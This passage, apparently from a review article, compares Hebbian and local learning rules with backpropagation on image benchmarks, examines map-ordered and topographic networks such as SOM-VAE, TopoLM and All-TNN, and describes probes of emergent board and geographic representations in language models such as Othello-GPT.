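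SoftHebb's advantage over strict competition was slight on handwritten digits in the original paper, *SoftHebb* (2021), but large on photographs. With one convolutional layer, Journé and colleagues obtained 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with soft competition, 62.7% with strict competition and 72.4% with backpropagation. Untrained random weights gave 63.9%, so strict competition was worse than no learning. With three convolutional layers of 96, 384 and 1,536 units per position, SoftHebb reached 80.3% after seeing each training image once, while backpropagation reached 84.0%.

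Several newer methods have reached similar accuracy. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Hebbian Principle*, trained each layer to preserve the similarities between its inputs while keeping its output features uncorrelated, and reached 81.1%. Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, extended VisNet with fixed filters for edges and colours, an associative memory and several learning rules, and reached 80.1%. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, returned to strict competition and reached 75.2% by adding inhibition between neighbouring units and a rule that weakens the connections of weakly active units.

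| Method | Layers, including readout | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Backpropagation for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krotov and Hopfield | 2 | 50.8% | 55.3%, same network |
| Convolutional SOM network (2019) | 4 | 73.7% | 84.0%, different network of equal depth |
| SoftHebb | 4 | 80.3% | 84.0%, same network |
| Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón | 4 | 75.2% | 75.2%, same network |
| Deng and colleagues | 4 | 81.1% | 84.0%, narrower network |
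| Fatan Serj and colleagues | 5 | 80.1% | 85.8%, similar number of weights |

The local rule's tie with backpropagation in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks, because the backpropagation version was weakly trained. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón trained both versions for only 20 passes through the data, using the layer design from Journé and colleagues. With backpropagation, that design reached 84.0% in the original work and 87.0% in tests reported in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

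Accuracy also depends on factors other than learning. Fatan Serj and colleagues tested their network before any learning, with random weights behind the fixed filters, and a linear probe reached 61.4%. Local learning therefore accounts for about 27% of the final accuracy above chance. They also chose their settings by comparing accuracy on labelled images, so labels influenced the design even though they never changed the weights below the readout.

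The methods that stack well have mostly dropped Kohonen's neighbourhood function, which creates a map by making nearby units learn the same things. Krotov and Hopfield instead push a runner-up away from the input, and SoftHebb's deep version pushes away every unit except the winner. When Fatan Serj and colleagues removed the rule that makes units in a layer respond differently from each other, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, more than when they removed any other part of the system. Deng and colleagues still reached 80.7% accuracy when they removed the term that preserves similarities and kept the one for uncorrelated features. Recognition seems to depend much more on units differing from each other than on their being arranged in order.

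### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. Journé and colleagues' deepest SoftHebb network, with five hidden layers, classified 27.3% of images correctly. Chance is 0.1%, and the same network with random weights scored 14.0%, so the layers had learned something useful.

They lacked the resources to train the same network on ImageNet by backpropagation. In January 2026, Hua and colleagues made the comparison on a SoftHebb-type network, where SoftHebb reached 26.1% accuracy and backpropagation 58.8%. On a second network, whose layers widened more slowly, the better of two local methods reached 19.4% and backpropagation 56.6%.

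The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, SoftHebb reached 81.0% and backpropagation reached 85.3%. The gap was therefore about four points on ten classes, compared with more than 30 on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Part of this difference may come from the amount of labelled data, since backpropagation can use a million labels to train every layer, while SoftHebb can use them only in the readout. SoftHebb can do better than backpropagation when there are few labels. On STL-10, which has many unlabelled photographs and few labelled ones, SoftHebb reached 76.2%, while a network trained by backpropagation on the labelled photographs alone reached 74.5%.

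### Why extra layers help less

On CIFAR-10, going from one convolutional layer to three raised SoftHebb's accuracy by 9.2 points and backpropagation's by 11.6. Depth helped SoftHebb only when each layer had several times as many units as the one before. Hua and colleagues also found that extra layers improved SoftHebb only in certain designs, but improved networks trained with an overall error in every design they tested.

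The usual explanation is credit assignment. Competitive learning fits a layer's units to whatever is frequent or varies strongly in that layer's input. That may differ from what later layers need, and no signal comes back from them to correct it.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first describes the background and is 10 or −10. The second describes the shape of an animal's ears and is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. All four combinations are equally common, and the first layer has two units. If the units divide the images by background, the mean squared error is 1. If they divide them by ears, it is 100. Competitive learning therefore favours the background. The next layer receives only the identity of the winning unit, and each unit wins equally often for cats and dogs, so that layer can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

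Backpropagation would avoid this, because errors in telling cats from dogs would change the first layer's weights until the layer responded to the ears. With four units instead of two, competitive learning could preserve both numbers, and the problem would disappear without any error signal. The argument therefore applies to layers with limited capacity, and wide layers should be less affected.

Deng and colleagues observed a loss of this kind when they trained decoders to rebuild photographs from the features of different networks. SoftHebb's features tended to lose the colours, which doesn't matter for recognising a ship but might for distinguishing two birds. Backpropagation also discards information, but the overall error determines which information it discards. In the same test, Deng and colleagues' own features allowed a more accurate reconstruction than those of a network trained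 by backpropagation.

Their own method also gained less from each additional layer. They suspect that noise accumulates from layer to layer, and that purely local learning has too little context to tell it from useful detail. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón describe a related problem with strict competition, whose sparse codes tend to generalise worse with every layer.

Fatan Serj and colleagues directly estimated how much accuracy their network loses by learning locally, by letting the readout's error pass back into it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.3 points, just over half of the 5.7-point gap to the backpropagation network. They attribute the rest of the gap to causes such as the fixed filters. But the change gave the network both credit assignment and labels, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and neither can any comparison with supervised backpropagation in the table.

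### Local objectives and wider layers

Self-supervised learning lets backpropagation work without labels, which makes it possible to separate credit assignment from labels. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained the same convolutional networks in two ways. In one, a single error at the top changed all the layers. In the other, each layer learned alone from its own error and was frozen before the next was added.

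Both versions received two altered copies of each photograph, with different crops, colours and sometimes a mirror image, and minimised an objective called Barlow Twins:

$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ in one copy and feature $j$ in the other. The first term makes each feature respond similarly to both copies, and the second makes different features respond differently. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

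In narrow networks, training with a single overall error was clearly better than training layer by layer. As the layers grew wider, the gap closed, which is what we would expect from the two-number example. In a four-layer network, making every layer 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.8 points with layer-by-layer training and by 8.0 points with the overall error. At that width, layer-by-layer training was slightly ahead in all three runs. In one run, it peaked at 78.3% and stayed near that level, while training with the overall error peaked at 77.4% and then fell to 75.4%. In eight-layer networks, making the layers 16 times wider raised accuracy by 12.0 points with layer-by-layer training and by 0.1 points with the overall error, which nearly closed the gap.

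This is good evidence that width can replace much of credit assignment in shallow networks, but making every layer 32 times as wide multiplies the number of weights between layers by about 1,000. In the widest four-layer network, training on the overall error also reached a lower value of the objective despite giving lower accuracy, so part of the reversal comes from an imperfect match between the objective and the task. With a different objective, SimCLR, the gap also shrank as the layers grew wider, but training on the overall error remained slightly better even at the greatest width. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that the brain, which is wide and has relatively few stages, may be well suited to local learning. Their networks had at most eight layers and used only tiny photographs, so the idea needs testing on a dataset like ImageNet.

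Other local objectives rely on prediction. In CLAPP, which Bernd Illing and colleagues introduced in 2021, each layer learns to predict its own response to another part of the same image and to distinguish it from responses to different images. A six-layer network trained this way reached 73.6% accuracy on STL-10, slightly below SoftHebb. Greedy InfoMax, a similar method, reached 81.9%, but each of its separately trained modules had at least 15 layers, trained together by ordinary backpropagation. SimCLR, which trains the whole network on a single error, reached 91.5%.

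Giving every layer the same task may also be a mistake. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports an argument by Nikhil Parthasarathy and colleagues that a layer's task should match what it can represent, which increases with depth. An early layer that sees only small patches cannot learn to recognise a dog from all sides, and may discard useful detail if trained to do so. Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore varied how strongly they altered the images for each layer.

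These methods are all self-organising in the sense that they learn without labels. Whether they also avoid a global error signal depends on how large the separately trained parts are. CLAPP's learning rule uses only signals near each connection, plus one indicating whether two inputs belong together. In the layer-by-layer networks of Deng and colleagues and of Mansur and Zylberberg, errors pass backwards through a small helper network attached to each layer, but never between layers. When a module has 15 layers, most of the credit assignment within it is ordinary backpropagation, so the claim to self-organisation is weak.

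The altered copies add another kind of guidance, because by cropping and recolouring the photographs, the designers specify that position and lighting do not matter. Kohonen's adaptive-subspace map also had to be given versions of the same pattern together. SoftHebb learns without such pairs, which makes it a purer case of self-organisation and may be one reason it learns less invariance.

### Feedback signals

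Feedback can carry context from the rest of the image instead of an error signal. In Fatan Serj and colleagues' system, the network processes each image once, retrieves a related pattern from its associative memory and sends it back to the lower layers, which then process the image again. Local rules train the feedback connections too. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points without this feedback. Such a system still organises itself, because the feedback contains no information about right and wrong answers.

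Hua and colleagues used a much more powerful signal, the sign of the overall error's gradient. It determines whether each weight goes up or down, while a competitive Hebbian rule determines how much the weight changes. On ImageNet, this raised the SoftHebb-type network's accuracy from 26.1% to 53.7%, not far from the 58.8% achieved with full backpropagation. With ResNet-50, a standard deep network, the method reached 73.1%, compared with 76.0% for backpropagation. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 87% in networks of 20 to 1,202 layers.

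The local rule also contributed. When Hua and colleagues used only the signs and changed every weight by the same amount, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.4% to 81.0% in the SoftHebb-type network, and from 86.7% to 63.2% in a 20-layer one. But the local rule alone had done badly on ImageNet, and adding the signs, one bit per weight, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Among these experiments, this result is the strongest support for the credit-assignment argument, although the signs also carry information from the labels.

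Hua and colleagues compare the sign to chemical messengers such as dopamine, which can reverse the direction in which a connection changes. The comparison is loose, because these chemicals spread over many connections at once, whereas this method calculates a separate sign for every weight. Calculating the signs requires backpropagation through the whole network with labelled images. The method is therefore supervised learning with a Hebbian component, and is not self-organisation in either sense.

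## What happens when map order is built into a deep network?

Backpropagation learns better features for recognising objects than stacked layers trained by local competition, but it doesn't arrange the units in each layer in any spatial order. Researchers have added that order by training a self-organising map on the features of a trained deep network, by including a map in a network while it is still learning, and by using a training objective that favours similarity between neighbouring units. The resulting layouts often resemble the brain's and can be easier to inspect. But adding order has rarely improved a network's performance, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

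### A map of a finished network's features

In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) started from AlexNet, a network trained by backpropagation to sort labelled photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran 50,000 photographs through it and recorded the responses of the 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer. They used these responses as inputs to a SOM of 20 × 20 units and left AlexNet unchanged.

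In people, one large stretch of the visual cortex responds more strongly to pictures of animals, and a neighbouring one responds more strongly to pictures of inanimate objects. A similar division separates things that are large in real life, such as tables, from small ones, such as mugs, even when the pictures are the same size. Doshi and Konkle tested their map on 240 pictures from an earlier brain-scanning study, and both divisions appeared. The map also had compact clusters of units that responded most to faces or to scenes.

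AlexNet has no special branch for faces or scenes, so the result supports the view that the brain's face and scene areas are parts of one continuous space of visual features spread over the cortex. Some neuroscientists instead regard these areas as separate modules. Some known aspects of the brain's layout did not appear on the map.

The map's divisions by animacy and size came mostly from the features AlexNet had learned through supervised training. Neither division appeared when Doshi and Konkle trained the map on an untrained AlexNet or on raw pixels, or when they gave its units random preferences. The map also started from the first two principal components of the features, and earlier studies had found that animacy and size lie along the leading components of such networks. Much of the sorting may therefore have been present in the starting arrangement, before any competition between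 units. Doshi and Konkle do not offer the learning rule as a model of how the cortex develops.

Researchers can also use a map like this to interpret a trained network. Doshi and Konkle tested their map with distorted pictures of animals and objects that kept the texture and rough form but that people could not recognise. The layout of preferences was almost the same as with normal pictures, with a correlation of 0.93 for animacy and 0.85 for size. The "animal" part of the map therefore responds to textures and shapes typical of animals. A researcher who had used only normal pictures might have concluded that AlexNet had learned a more abstract concept.

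*Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* applied the same approach to other senses and produced orderly maps from models of vision, touch and hearing. But adding a map afterwards does not change the network's representations, so it cannot change what the network can do.

### Maps as codebooks

A map can influence learning if it sits inside the network. The usual starting point is the VQ-VAE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017. An encoder network turns an image into a set of vectors, the model replaces each vector with the nearest one in a codebook, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. The image becomes a sequence of code numbers, which another network can learn to generate much as a language model generates words. The standard way to update the codebook is a form of k-means with running averages, which is Kohonen's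 rule without the updates to neighbouring units.

Most networks with a built-in map minimise a combined loss, which *SOM-CPC* writes in the general form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i h_{ci}\,\lVert z - m_i \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the encoder's output, $c$ is the winner for it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the map matters. For a given winner, reducing the second term, the map term, moves each weight vector $m_i$ towards $z$, as Kohonen's rule does. But backpropagation can also change the encoder so that $z$ moves towards the weight vectors. The network can therefore learn features that suit the map, whereas an ordinary SOM has to work with fixed data. The task loss has to keep the encoded inputs apart, because the map term would be zero if the encoder gave every input the same vector and every weight vector matched it.

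*SOM-VAE* (Fortuin, Hüser and colleagues, 2018) used this design to group handwritten digits with 16 units. The groups' agreement with the true digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.594 for SOM-VAE, compared with 0.541 for k-means and 0.409 for a VQ-VAE.

SOM-VAE differs from the VQ-VAE in how it trains the encoder, as well as in having a map. Choosing a winner is an all-or-nothing step, so backpropagation cannot carry the error through it to the encoder. A VQ-VAE copies the error signal across that step. Fortuin and colleagues instead had their network reconstruct the input a second time, directly from the encoder's output. A version with the map and the VQ-VAE's copying scored only 0.436 on digits and 0.444 on pictures of clothing, where the VQ-VAE scored 0.517. The second reconstruction therefore seems to account for most of the gain. The comparison did not include a network with the second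 reconstruction and no map, which would have shown what the map added.

Fortuin and colleagues also grouped the records of intensive-care patients and checked how well the groups predicted the patients' condition over the next six hours. SOM-VAE scored 0.0407 and k-means 0.0411. Adding a model of how patients move from one map unit to another raised SOM-VAE's score to 0.0474, but all three scores are close to zero.

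Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the codebook's update rule. On CIFAR-10, the final reconstruction error was 0.0519 without neighbour updates and 0.0518 or 0.0521 with them, depending on the neighbourhood's shape. Kohonen's rule reduced the error faster at first, but its lead had shrunk to less than 5% by the time the error was within 10% of its final value.

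The neighbourhood helped much more when the program was badly configured. With one poor choice of starting values and update rule, the error was 148.8 without neighbours and 51.8 with them, probably because a code that wins nothing still moves when its neighbours win. But this configuration is easy to correct without a map, since the ordinary rule works just as well if the programmer starts each code's running count at one and updates every code at every step.

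Reconstruction may be a poor task to combine with a map, because the encoder has to keep a signal's noise to rebuild it exactly, while a map needs features that ignore it. SOM-CPC therefore uses prediction. The network sees the recent past of a signal and has to pick out the features of the next stretch from among those of other stretches. In a test on artificial waves whose frequency drifted slowly, the frequency associated with the winning unit had a mean squared error of 0.72, compared with 8.02 for SOM-VAE.

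Nearly all of this improvement came from the prediction task. When the researchers trained the predictive network first and added a SOM afterwards, the error was 0.84. The difference from 0.72 was small compared with the variation between signals, so in this test building the map into the network was hardly better than adding it after training.

### Learning one class after another

A network trained on something new often loses what it learned earlier, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A SOM should be less prone to it, since each input mainly changes one part of the map. But if the map is trained only on shoes for long enough, units that had learned shirts also drift towards shoes.

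Urbanik and Gajewski (2025), in *SatSOM*, gave every unit its own learning rate $\lambda_i$ and radius $\sigma_i$, which shrink as the unit learns:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i\,e^{-a\theta_i}, \qquad \sigma_i \leftarrow \sigma_i\,e^{-b\theta_i}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the neighbourhood function, which is 1 for the winner. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$, ten wins reduce a unit's radius from 10 grid steps to 1.4 but lower its learning rate by only a tenth. A unit stops affecting its neighbours long before it stops learning. Heavily used areas of the map gradually stop changing, and new classes occupy less-used areas.

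In the test, each map was trained on ten classes of images, one after another, each only once. An ordinary SOM then classified 32.1% of clothing pictures and 23.7% of handwritten Japanese characters correctly. SatSOM reached 77.0% and 90.1%. An earlier map in which each unit also had its own learning settings reached 75.1% and 81.6%. A program that stored every training image and compared new images with the stored ones reached 85.0% and 96.1%.

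Freezing prevents much of the forgetting, but SatSOM also has a large memory of 10,000 units, or one for every four or five training images. Each unit learns class labels along with its weights, so the method is supervised. Here it is a single map working on raw pixels, although Urbanik and Gajewski also designed it to work on the features of a frozen deep network.

### Training a whole network to be orderly

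A topographic network gives its units fixed positions on a sheet, usually one sheet per layer. Backpropagation trains the network on its task, and either an extra loss or restricted wiring makes neighbouring units respond alike. Unlike a Kohonen map, the network has no winning unit or neighbourhood update, and it needs a global error signal to organise itself.

Hyodong Lee and colleagues introduced the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) for vision in 2020, and Eshed Margalit and colleagues extended it to all layers in 2024. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the same kind of spatial loss to a language model. For pairs of units in a layer, the program calculates how strongly their responses correlate and the inverse of their distance on the sheet. It then compares the list of correlations $r$ with the list of inverse distances $d$:

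$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, d)\big)$$

The total loss is the task loss plus a multiple of $SL$ for every layer.

Suppose units A, B and C stand in a row. The responses of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do those of B and C, while those of A and C have a correlation of only 0.2. The inverse distances for the same pairs are 1, 1 and ½, so the two lists are perfectly correlated and the loss is 0. In the order A, C, B, the loss is 0.75. The loss depends only on the pattern of the correlations, not their size, so correlations of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02 in the first order would also give a loss of 0.

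Placing similar units together does not in itself affect a network's accuracy, because its outputs do not depend on the units' positions. A spatial loss lowers accuracy only if it also changes what the units respond to, for instance by making neighbouring units more alike than training on the task alone would.

TopoLM has 12 blocks of layers, with 784 units on each 28 × 28 sheet. It learned to predict the next word from 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the units' positions differently in each layer so that the network could not satisfy the spatial loss by passing the same pattern from one layer to the next.

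Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, made neighbouring units' weights alike instead of their responses. Their program draws the first incoming weight of every unit as an image over the sheet, the second weight as another image, and so on. It blurs each image $w_k$ by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, and compares the result $b_k$ with the original:

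$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\operatorname{mean}_k\,\cos(w_k, b_k)$$

The cosine of two images is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when blurring changes nothing except possibly the overall strength of the weights. The program multiplies this loss by a number $\tau$ and adds the result to the task loss. Deb and colleagues trained vision networks on labelled ImageNet photographs and language models on Wikipedia and other web text.

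Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, also penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units, but did not use convolution. Each unit in their All-TNN learns its own weights, so the network can detect different features in different parts of the image. They trained six of these layers on 1.5 million labelled images in 565 categories.

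Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024), in *Topoformer*, produced order through wiring. In a language model's attention layers, each word has a query and a key, and the match between one word's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Normally, each number in the query multiplies the corresponding number in the key. Topoformer arranges the numbers on grids and matches each number in the key with the sum of a patch of numbers in the query:

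$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QMK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\, W_{\text{local}}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, the keys and the values (the information to pass on), and $d$ is the length of a key. The matrix $M$ marks which numbers belong to each patch. $W_{\text{local}}$ connects each output only to nearby values, which makes the values and outputs orderly too.

T. Anderson Keller and Max Welling's topographic autoencoders (2021) build map order into a statistical model of the data. The model assumes that neighbouring units tend to be strongly active at the same time, though their activations may have opposite signs. Deb and colleagues say this approach encourages redundancy.

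### What order costs

The fairest test compares an ordered network with an otherwise identical network that lacks map order and was trained in the same way. BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a language model scores the grammatical sentence higher in each of many pairs, and GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The two GLUE results in the table come from different training and scoring methods, so they are comparable only within a row.

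| Network | Test | With order | Ordinary twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | BLiMP | 71% | 76% |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 68 | 65 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Topoformer, 1 layer, patches only | Film reviews, positive or negative | 81% | 83% |
| Topoformer, 1 layer, patches and local outputs | Film reviews, positive or negative | 75% | 83% |

Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, and TopoLM's lead over that baseline was about a fifth smaller than that of the matching model without map order. Rathi and colleagues describe this drop as close to zero. TopoLM was also worse at predicting the next token, the task it was trained on. Its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 21.6 equally likely options, compared with 19.4 for the other model.

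The rise on GLUE is the clearest case here of an ordered network beating its unordered counterpart on a test of ability. Rathi and colleagues suspect that the spatial loss, which they kept during fine-tuning on each task, prevented overfitting to the small training sets. Many other constraints on a network can do this, so the result does not show that spatial order itself helped. The comparison also involved only one trained model of each kind.

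Topoformer's twin had a single attention head, meaning one set of queries and keys per layer, whereas ordinary models use several in parallel. Binhuraib and colleagues used one head so that the map order would extend across the whole layer. A version with several heads scored 78.1 on GLUE, and using one head lowered the score almost as much as imposing the order did.

For vision, Deb and colleagues report that when they imposed order at places in the network similar to those in TDANN, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3% from the ordinary network's level, compared with 6% for TDANN. The comparison is not exact, because TDANN learned without labels and their network learned with them. Stronger order reduced accuracy further, by 25% at the highest setting, $\tau = 50$, though an earlier network with local sideways connections had lost 41%. A larger network can make up for the loss, since the 50-layer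 ResNet-50 with mild order was about as accurate as an ordinary 18-layer ResNet-18.

### Does order make a network more like the brain?

A network trained to make neighbouring units respond alike will almost inevitably form clusters, so their existence is weak evidence about the brain. The distinctions that separate the clusters are more informative, because the spatial loss does not specify them.

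TopoLM developed separate clusters for nouns and verbs, like those seen in human brain scans. On a scale where 0 means no spatial pattern and 1 a perfectly smooth one, the noun–verb map scored 0.96 in the brain, 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in its twin. Rathi and colleagues then blurred the networks' responses to imitate a scanner, which averages over many cells. This raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the twin's to 0.60. Blurring can therefore create much of the apparent order, and the brain's cells may be less well sorted than its high score suggests.

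A second result is harder to attribute to the spatial loss alone. An earlier brain study had found separate responses to nouns and verbs for concrete words but not for abstract ones. TopoLM scored 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the twin scored about 0.1 for both. The brain's language areas also respond more to sentences than to unconnected words, but neither network reproduced this.

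Map order did not make the language models' responses themselves more brain-like. TopoLM predicted brain activity slightly less well than its non-topographic counterpart (0.78 versus 0.80). Binhuraib and colleagues compared Topoformer with scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, and found shared patterns whether or not the model was topographic. Deb and colleagues' vision networks predicted brain responses better than TDANN did, but both are ordered, so that comparison cannot show the effect of order.

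All-TNN gives a better-controlled result for layout. Its first layer developed a smooth map of edge angles, like the one in cats and primates, and its last layer developed clusters for faces, places and tools. A network with the same local wiring but no spatial loss developed neither. All-TNN also devoted more varied features to the centre of the image, much as the visual cortex devotes more cells to the centre of gaze. Disabling half the units in the regions with the most varied features reduced accuracy to 58% of its original level, while the same damage in uniform regions reduced it to 91%.

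Lu and colleagues also compared All-TNN's mistakes with people's. Thirty people identified objects that flashed for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 places on a screen. They did better where such objects usually appear in photographs, with a correlation of 0.56 between accuracy and frequency. The correlation was 0.45 for All-TNN and 0.23 for a convolutional network. But a convolutional network uses the same features everywhere, so it cannot easily learn that kites usually appear near the top of a picture. Testing the locally wired network without spatial loss could have shown whether order mattered or only the freedom to learn different features in different places. Lu and colleagues left it out of this comparison because it had no meaningful map.

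### Are ordered networks easier to shrink?

Neighbouring units that respond alike carry overlapping information, which could make a network easier to compress. Deb and colleagues measured the overlap by the effective dimensionality of a layer's responses:

$$D = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component. Four components with equal variance give a dimensionality of 4, but variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7. More ordered networks had lower dimensionality, but accuracy was not significantly related to dimensionality.

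Low dimensionality is not clearly an advantage, though Deb and colleagues take it as a sign of brain-like efficiency. They cite a paper by Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner in support, but its title states that good models of the visual cortex "benefit from high latent dimensionality".

When they pruned networks by setting the smallest weights to zero, ordered vision and language networks lost less performance than ordinary ones. They also shrank the ordered sheets of a language model, which reduced the whole model from 125.6 to 102.3 million weights (19%). Strongly ordered versions kept most of their performance.

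This second result follows partly from the training, because the loss rewards weights that survive shrinking and enlarging, and the test then shrinks them. The method also failed on convolutional networks, whose accuracy fell to zero. Ordered networks often start with lower accuracy, so a smaller drop does not guarantee a better result after compression. Anyone who wants a small model would need to know whether the shrunken network performs better than an ordinary one trained at that size from the start.

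### Are they easier to read?

Map order makes visible some differences that people would otherwise have to search for. In SOM-CPC's map of recordings of ten people reading aloud, two of the readers were each split into two separate clusters. Each reader's two clusters contained different book chapters, and listening to the recordings revealed that the room acoustics had changed. A plot of the leading principal components did not show this split, and none of the labels recorded it.

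Order also means that a small move on the grid usually leads to a code with a similar meaning. In Irie and colleagues' networks, neighbouring codes mostly stood for similar colours. Shifting every code in a picture by one grid step left the picture noisy but recognisable, whereas shifting the code numbers by one in an ordinary codebook produced pure noise. However, colour is a simple feature, and Irie and colleagues thought other visualisation methods might work just as well for interpreting a network.

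Language is a harder test. Binhuraib and colleagues gave Topoformer eight sets of 76 sentences, with each set contrasting two conditions. Its last layer had clear regions that responded more strongly to living or non-living subjects, and to concrete or abstract ones. The regions for grammatical contrasts were weak. Even for the clear contrasts, the whole sheet responded in nearly the same way to both kinds of sentence, and the differences were small deviations from that shared pattern. The map can show where these differences are strongest, but individual units still helped represent several unrelated concepts, as they do in ordinary language models.

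## How much structure and skill does learning without labels produce at scale?

Large networks develop orderly representations even without a built-in map. For each input, a layer's units produce a vector of numbers called activations. Related inputs have vectors in related positions, although the units are not arranged on a sheet. Most of these networks learn first from unlabelled text or images, so they are the largest test so far of learning without labels.

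### Learning by prediction

A language model receives a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next. It adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%.

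Image networks train on other tasks. In contrastive learning, the network receives two altered copies of each photograph and has to match each copy to its partner among copies of other photographs. In self-distillation, a "student" network has to reproduce the output of a "teacher" that receives a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph, so designers add safeguards against this. DINO, a well-known version from Meta, divides each image among thousands of learned prototypes, much like the soft competition in SoftHebb.

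These methods learn without labels, as Kohonen's map does, but they use backpropagation to optimise one objective for the whole network. They therefore provide little evidence about his local learning rule.

### A game board inside a language model

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", from 20 million games of random legal play, without the rules or a picture of the board.

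After training, the model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

A record of the board is useful because it helps the network lower its loss. If ten moves are legal and equally likely, a model that gives each of them a 10% probability has an average loss of 2.3, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 60 playable squares has a loss of 4.1. To separate legal from illegal moves, the network has to compute which squares each player's discs occupy.

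Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, but probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did worse because the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, so the code for a black disc changes at every turn. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty was right 99.6% of the time, while one for black, white or empty reached only 75%.

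A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both groups also changed the activations. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" or "yours" at one square to flip one disc in the network's record of the board, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the change and 0.10 with it, so the network uses its record of the board. In the second half of the game, however, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well.

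Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated it with seven types of language model and matched their representations to board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples of the match. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a program that recorded who placed each disc but never flipped any. It correctly classified 80% of squares as black, white or empty, which was better than the linear probe. When the categories were mine, yours or empty, it got 81% right, well below the probe's 99%, so the network must also track which discs change colour.

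An ordinary linear probe has a separate direction for each of three states on 64 squares, 192 in total. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead built each direction from one vector for the square and one for its state. Their probe was just as accurate with 42% fewer parameters. It had no information about where the squares lie, yet the square vectors formed a curved surface with the rows and columns in order. This closely resembles topographic order, except that neighbouring squares have similar vectors instead of neighbouring units.

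The model has learned the rules imperfectly, and its first choice of move is much more reliable than its full set of probabilities. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58.

### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the Llama-2 language models represent where places are. They ran 39,585 place names through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from them. On places not used to train it, the probe for the largest model scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The score was 0.86 for places in the United States and about 0.84 for the years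 in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

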